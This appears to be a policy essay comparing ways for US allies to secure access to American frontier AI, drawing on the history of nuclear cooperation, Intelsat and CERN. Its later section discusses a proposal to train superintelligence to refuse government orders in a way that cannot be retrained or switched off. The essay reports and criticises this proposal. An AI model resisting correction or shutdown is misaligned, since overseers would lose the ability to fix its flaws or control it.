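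Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt restored cooperation on 19 August 1943 with the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Their countries would pool scientists and resources, and neither would use the atomic bomb against a third party without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the work programme and allocate scarce materials. The terms already favoured the United States. Scientists working on the same problems would share everything, but the committee would decide case by case what to share about large plants, most of which were American. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

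In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full military and commercial collaboration on atomic energy would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement because someone had misfiled it among naval papers.

In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, then asked for help with plutonium reactors. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it might include plant designs. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes the dispute.

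Congress soon made most of this cooperation illegal. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* banned exchanges with other nations on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on data about making bombs or bomb material to give a foreign country an advantage faced up to 20 years in prison. A treaty or other international agreement could override the law only if it was newer than the law and the Senate or Congress had approved it. The Quebec Agreement met neither condition, because it predated the law and had been kept secret from the Senate. Senator Brien McMahon, the law's sponsor, told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such law if senators had seen the agreement, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. McMahon may have been speaking out of politeness, but the secrecy did leave Britain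 without defenders in Congress.

Britain still had some leverage, because the two countries had agreed in 1946 to split new uranium ore equally. British stocks piled up while the American programme ran short. Under a new arrangement in January 1948, Washington got most of the ore and Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its say over the use of the bomb. Arneson concedes that the United States then shared less than Britain wanted.

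Close cooperation returned only after Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Congress had loosened the ban slightly with *Public Law 235* (1951) and changed the law again before the two governments' *Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1958) took effect. The agreement's preamble notes that both countries had made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons. The promise is soft because each government shares only what it thinks will help its own defence without unreasonable risk. After the first ten years, either government could end the exchange of information at five-year intervals with a year's notice. The agreement has nonetheless lasted 68 years, and an amendment extended it in 2024, according to *US and Britain extend treaty on use of atomic energy* (Aliyeva, 2024).

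The 1944 promise was worded more firmly than the 1958 one, but it lasted less than two years, and Britain could not take back the knowledge its scientists had already shared. In 1958, Britain had the support of Congress and weapons knowledge that the Americans valued. Allies negotiating over AI should therefore get important terms into American law and avoid handing over everything the United States wants at the start.

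### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is private ownership. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US government owned all material for bombs and nearly all the plants that could make it in quantity. Today companies own the frontier AI models and earn money by selling them abroad. Allies can sign contracts with these companies, and cutting allies off hurts American businesses that can lobby against it. But a company can also refuse access on its own, and it cannot make commitments for the US government.

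In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An official said this was "because they're American companies," according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying that only some American organisations had the model. By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal was good news for Britain, but it also showed that the institute's early access depends on the White House's current view.

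In some respects, allies also have a stronger bargaining position than Britain had, because American companies need new chips and machines from them every year. But their fallback of building their own frontier model is worse than Britain's was. Unlike Britain's first bomb, which remained a usable weapon, an allied model would fall behind within months unless its builders kept spending.

### Declarations

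A political declaration is the easiest commitment to obtain because ministers can sign it without a legislature's approval. In the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, the United States and nine partners promised to strengthen safeguards against the theft or transfer of sensitive AI technology. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that they will also share information on where their supply chains need diversifying. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

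Nobody checks whether governments comply with the declaration, and one that ignored it would lose only some goodwill. The danger is that allies will tighten their own controls, as Washington wants, and treat the friendly wording on access as a promise. The declaration's working groups could still help allies draft a rule requiring notice before access is cut off.

### Contracts for hosting data centres

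Forethought suggests that allies host secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. The host and the company can agree on this directly, although the US government may have to license the chips. The host can check compliance by running the same tasks on its own account and an American customer's, which would reveal whether the host was getting a weaker or older model.

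If the company broke the contract, the host could sue or cut the power. A one-gigawatt site contains about $50 billion of chips and buildings, based on Leicht's cost estimates for an allied frontier project, so the company would have a lot to lose. But such contracts usually excuse a company that has to obey its own government. The loss would also fall on the company's shareholders, not on the officials who ordered the cut-off.

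Forethought expects companies to welcome foreign sites because the sites strengthen their position against the US government. A company with a third of its capacity abroad would argue hard against an export order. But the US government could respond by blocking new chips for the foreign sites, and the chips already there would lose most of their value within a few years. Allies competing to host the same company might also weaken their oversight of it.

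### Equity stakes

Shares give allies a claim on AI profits even if they are not allowed to use the models. Forethought suggests that allies buy stakes. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* goes further and proposes that companies with shareholders from many countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all economically useful mental work. Governments would regulate the companies, strengthen their corporate governance and reduce the risk that a state seizes the shares. The paper argues that this is more practical than an international project, especially if AGI arrives soon.

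An ally can buy listed shares in US companies within days, and audited accounts show whether it gets its part of the profits. But the US government can block a large stake if it considers the investment a security risk. It could also freeze shares in a serious dispute, as Western governments froze Russian central bank reserves in 2022. Freezing shares would alarm other foreign investors in America, so the commitment is fairly strong in peacetime.

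Owning shares would not have restored anyone's access in June 2026. It might also make allied governments worse regulators, since a finance ministry that earned billions from OpenAI would have a reason to oppose delaying the company's next model.

### A treaty trading chips for access

Under a chips-for-access treaty, allies would keep supplying chips and chipmaking equipment, and the United States would keep its frontier models open to them. Forethought proposes that allies get the same commercial terms as American companies, and that their armed forces get comparable access. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would be natural members. Taiwan would need a separate arrangement because the United States does not recognise it as a state.

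The United States could make its commitments in a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate, or in a law passed by majorities in both houses. Congressional approval would avoid the main weakness of the Quebec Agreement. A later Congress could still override the treaty in American law, but a president could no longer cut off access with a letter to a company unless the treaty allowed it. Washington would insist on an emergency exception. Allies could accept one that expired after, for example, 30 days unless both sides agreed to extend it.

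Customs records would show whether allies had delivered the machines. Allies would find it much harder to tell whether Washington was keeping its commitments, because a company could give them its best public model while the US government used a better one in secret. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem if they were free to tell allied governments which models existed.

If Washington broke the treaty, allies would stop their deliveries, so they should deliver in small instalments and avoid building up American stocks years in advance. In the invented example, the threat to stop deliveries works while Washington expects to need at least five more quarters of supplies, but fails when it needs only three. A treaty could also make Washington stop needing allied supplies sooner, because a government that feels dependent on foreign suppliers has more reason to replace them.

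Forethought's fallback for allies, preparing to turn to China, has become riskier. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a leaked State Department letter warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. An ally that openly prepared to turn to China could lose American cooperation before any dispute arose in which that option would be useful.

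### Intelsat, CERN and a jointly governed project

Allies could instead ask to own and govern the most advanced AI jointly with the United States. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system, as a precedent. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. The United States had the technology and money to build a system alone, but it wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union and needed other countries' consent for ground stations.

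Intelsat's members invested money and paid for the satellite time they used. In return they got service, a share of the profits and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. They received these benefits as the project went along, so they did not have to rely on the United States to reward them at the end.

Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. Its share could fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5 percent. On fourteen important kinds of decision, the United States also needed votes worth 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States needed at least one European country. If members could not agree on budgets, contracts or launches within 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5 percent from other members. The Europeans could therefore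 delay these decisions but not block them forever, although in practice most votes were unanimous.

The founders signed only interim agreements in 1964, and the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later, which it did. From 1973 its share of votes could not exceed 40 percent, and the American company that had managed the system began to hand over control. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Washington was giving up power it would probably have lost. If the American lead in AI grows, Washington will have less reason to make similar concessions.

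Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AI in a draft treaty. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Countries that follow the rules would get 10 percent. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies' shares would carry no votes.

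The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the rules it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of its eight partners. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

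Voting rules don't help if the strongest member can leave and take the technology with it. Half of the project's computing power would therefore be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries could switch off its data centres. The project would encrypt each model's parameters and divide them among the nine founding countries, six of which would have to agree to unlock them. Engineers have not shown that a company could train and run a frontier model under these conditions. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade in AI.

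The plan needs the consent of the president, Congress and companies that would have to stop their own frontier training. It could also make AI more dangerous. Training runs would be 3 to 10 times larger than they would otherwise be, which would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this in exchange for more control over when to pause. Involving more countries would also create more opportunities for spying. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that it would be hard or impossible to stop the technology from spreading. Forethought worries about bureaucracy and about concentrating so much power in one project, and says the details of its plan are almost certainly wrong.

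CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, is a more equal model. Each member state has one vote, contributions depend mainly on national income, and CERN publishes its results and does no military work. These rules suit basic research, but for frontier AI they would require the United States to accept the same vote as Portugal and publish results that could help people build weapons. A CERN-like body makes more sense for research on testing and controlling AI, where allies want to share results.

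### Letting allies disable US data centres

Forethought's 2026 essay on middle powers goes further than shared switches for a joint project, suggesting that allies eventually demand "kill switches" on American data centres. These would let allies destroy the data centres if the United States took their chips, built superintelligence and then withdrew access. The essay credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a research group, and mentions a variant that puts the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. According to the essay, allies would make this demand only once governments take superintelligence seriously.

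Washington and the companies would have to let foreigners control equipment that hospitals, banks and the US armed forces depend on. Allies would need to know that the switches worked, which regular tests on a single building could show. They would also need broad inspection of power use and chip deliveries to rule out secret data centres without switches. The United States would want proof that nobody else, above all China, could trigger the switches.

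An ally might also be afraid to use this power. Destroying the data centres would end its own access and risk American retaliation. A threat to stop chip exports has the same weakness. A reversible design would be more credible. For example, chips could stop working unless several governments renewed a digital permit every month. The allies would then only have to withhold a signature, and could restore service when the dispute was over.

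Accidents are the most serious new danger. Suppose each of eight allies has a 1 percent chance per year of triggering its switch by mistake, through a hack or in a quarrel about something else. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one wrongful shutdown in ten years is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55 percent. If a shutdown required at least two allies to act in the same year, the probability would fall to about 3 percent. But Washington could then prevent a shutdown by winning over seven of the allies with separate deals, instead of all eight.

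### AI that refuses to subjugate other countries

Forethought's other radical proposal is to train superintelligence to refuse to help the United States attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty, even on a president's orders. The AI could still make the United States far richer than every other country. The essay also considers training it to keep giving other countries equal access to frontier AI.

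On the optimistic view, the United States would give up little by making such commitments, because most Americans do not want to conquer Denmark or Japan. In return, other countries would cooperate economically and have no reason to attack American data centres.

Forethought has serious doubts, however. For the commitment to bind, the United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one, change the law or send soldiers to destroy its computers. In effect, the government would permanently hand political and military power to an AI, which might "seem insane" to Americans, according to the essay. Nobody could then correct any flaw in the AI. The plan would deliberately remove people's ability to correct and shut down advanced systems, which safety researchers generally want to preserve.

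Allied testers could check how a model responds to orders to invade a neighbour, but they could not easily show that it would still refuse after its owners had spent a month trying to change it. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. If the model's training held, allies would not need a penalty for breaches, but if it failed, they might not find out until they could no longer respond.

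The instruction not to interfere with sovereignty is also hard to define. An AI that followed it might refuse to enforce sanctions, or to help defend Taiwan if it judged a strike on Chinese bases to be aggression. A two-year commitment would be less frightening than a permanent one, but the United States could wait for it to expire.

Forethought expects that governments would hand over control gradually, without noticing when they could no longer take it back. That is a good reason to begin with reversible steps. Forethought recommends that allies press for transparency about the rules given to powerful AI in the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Even these recommendations conflict with current American policy, since the White House told agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to prevent companies from restricting how American forces use AI.

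### Comparing the mechanisms

Over the next few years, allies would probably gain most from an American law that requires notice before their access to a model is cut off, backed by chip deliveries in instalments and data centres on allied soil to deter a breach. The two radical proposals could bind Washington more tightly, but they could also cause disasters worse than losing access to a model.

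| Mechanism | Speed | Enforceability | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Weeks or months, because ministers can sign alone | Very low, because there are no inspections or penalties | High, because signatories give up little |
| Data-centre contract | Months to sign, but years to build a large site | Medium against the company, low against Washington, which can forbid it to deliver | High, because host and company both gain |
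| Equity stake | Days for listed shares | Fairly high for profits, which courts protect, but very low for access | High for small stakes, low for large ones that Washington may block |
| Chips-for-access treaty | A year or more, because Congress or the Senate must approve it | Medium while America needs allied supplies, then falling | Low to medium, because Washington would lose freedom to act quickly |
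| Joint project | At least two years, the time Intelsat took to set up | Low with votes alone, higher if allies also hold switches and parts of the models | Low, because companies must give up their own frontier training |
| Ability to disable data centres | Years, because engineers must install and test the switches | High for a reversible switch, lower for destruction, which allies may not dare to use | Very low, because it gives foreigners power over essential American services |
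| AI that refuses to subjugate states | Unknown, because nobody can yet make such training permanent | Complete if it works, none if someone can retrain the AI | Very low if irrevocable, somewhat better for published rules |
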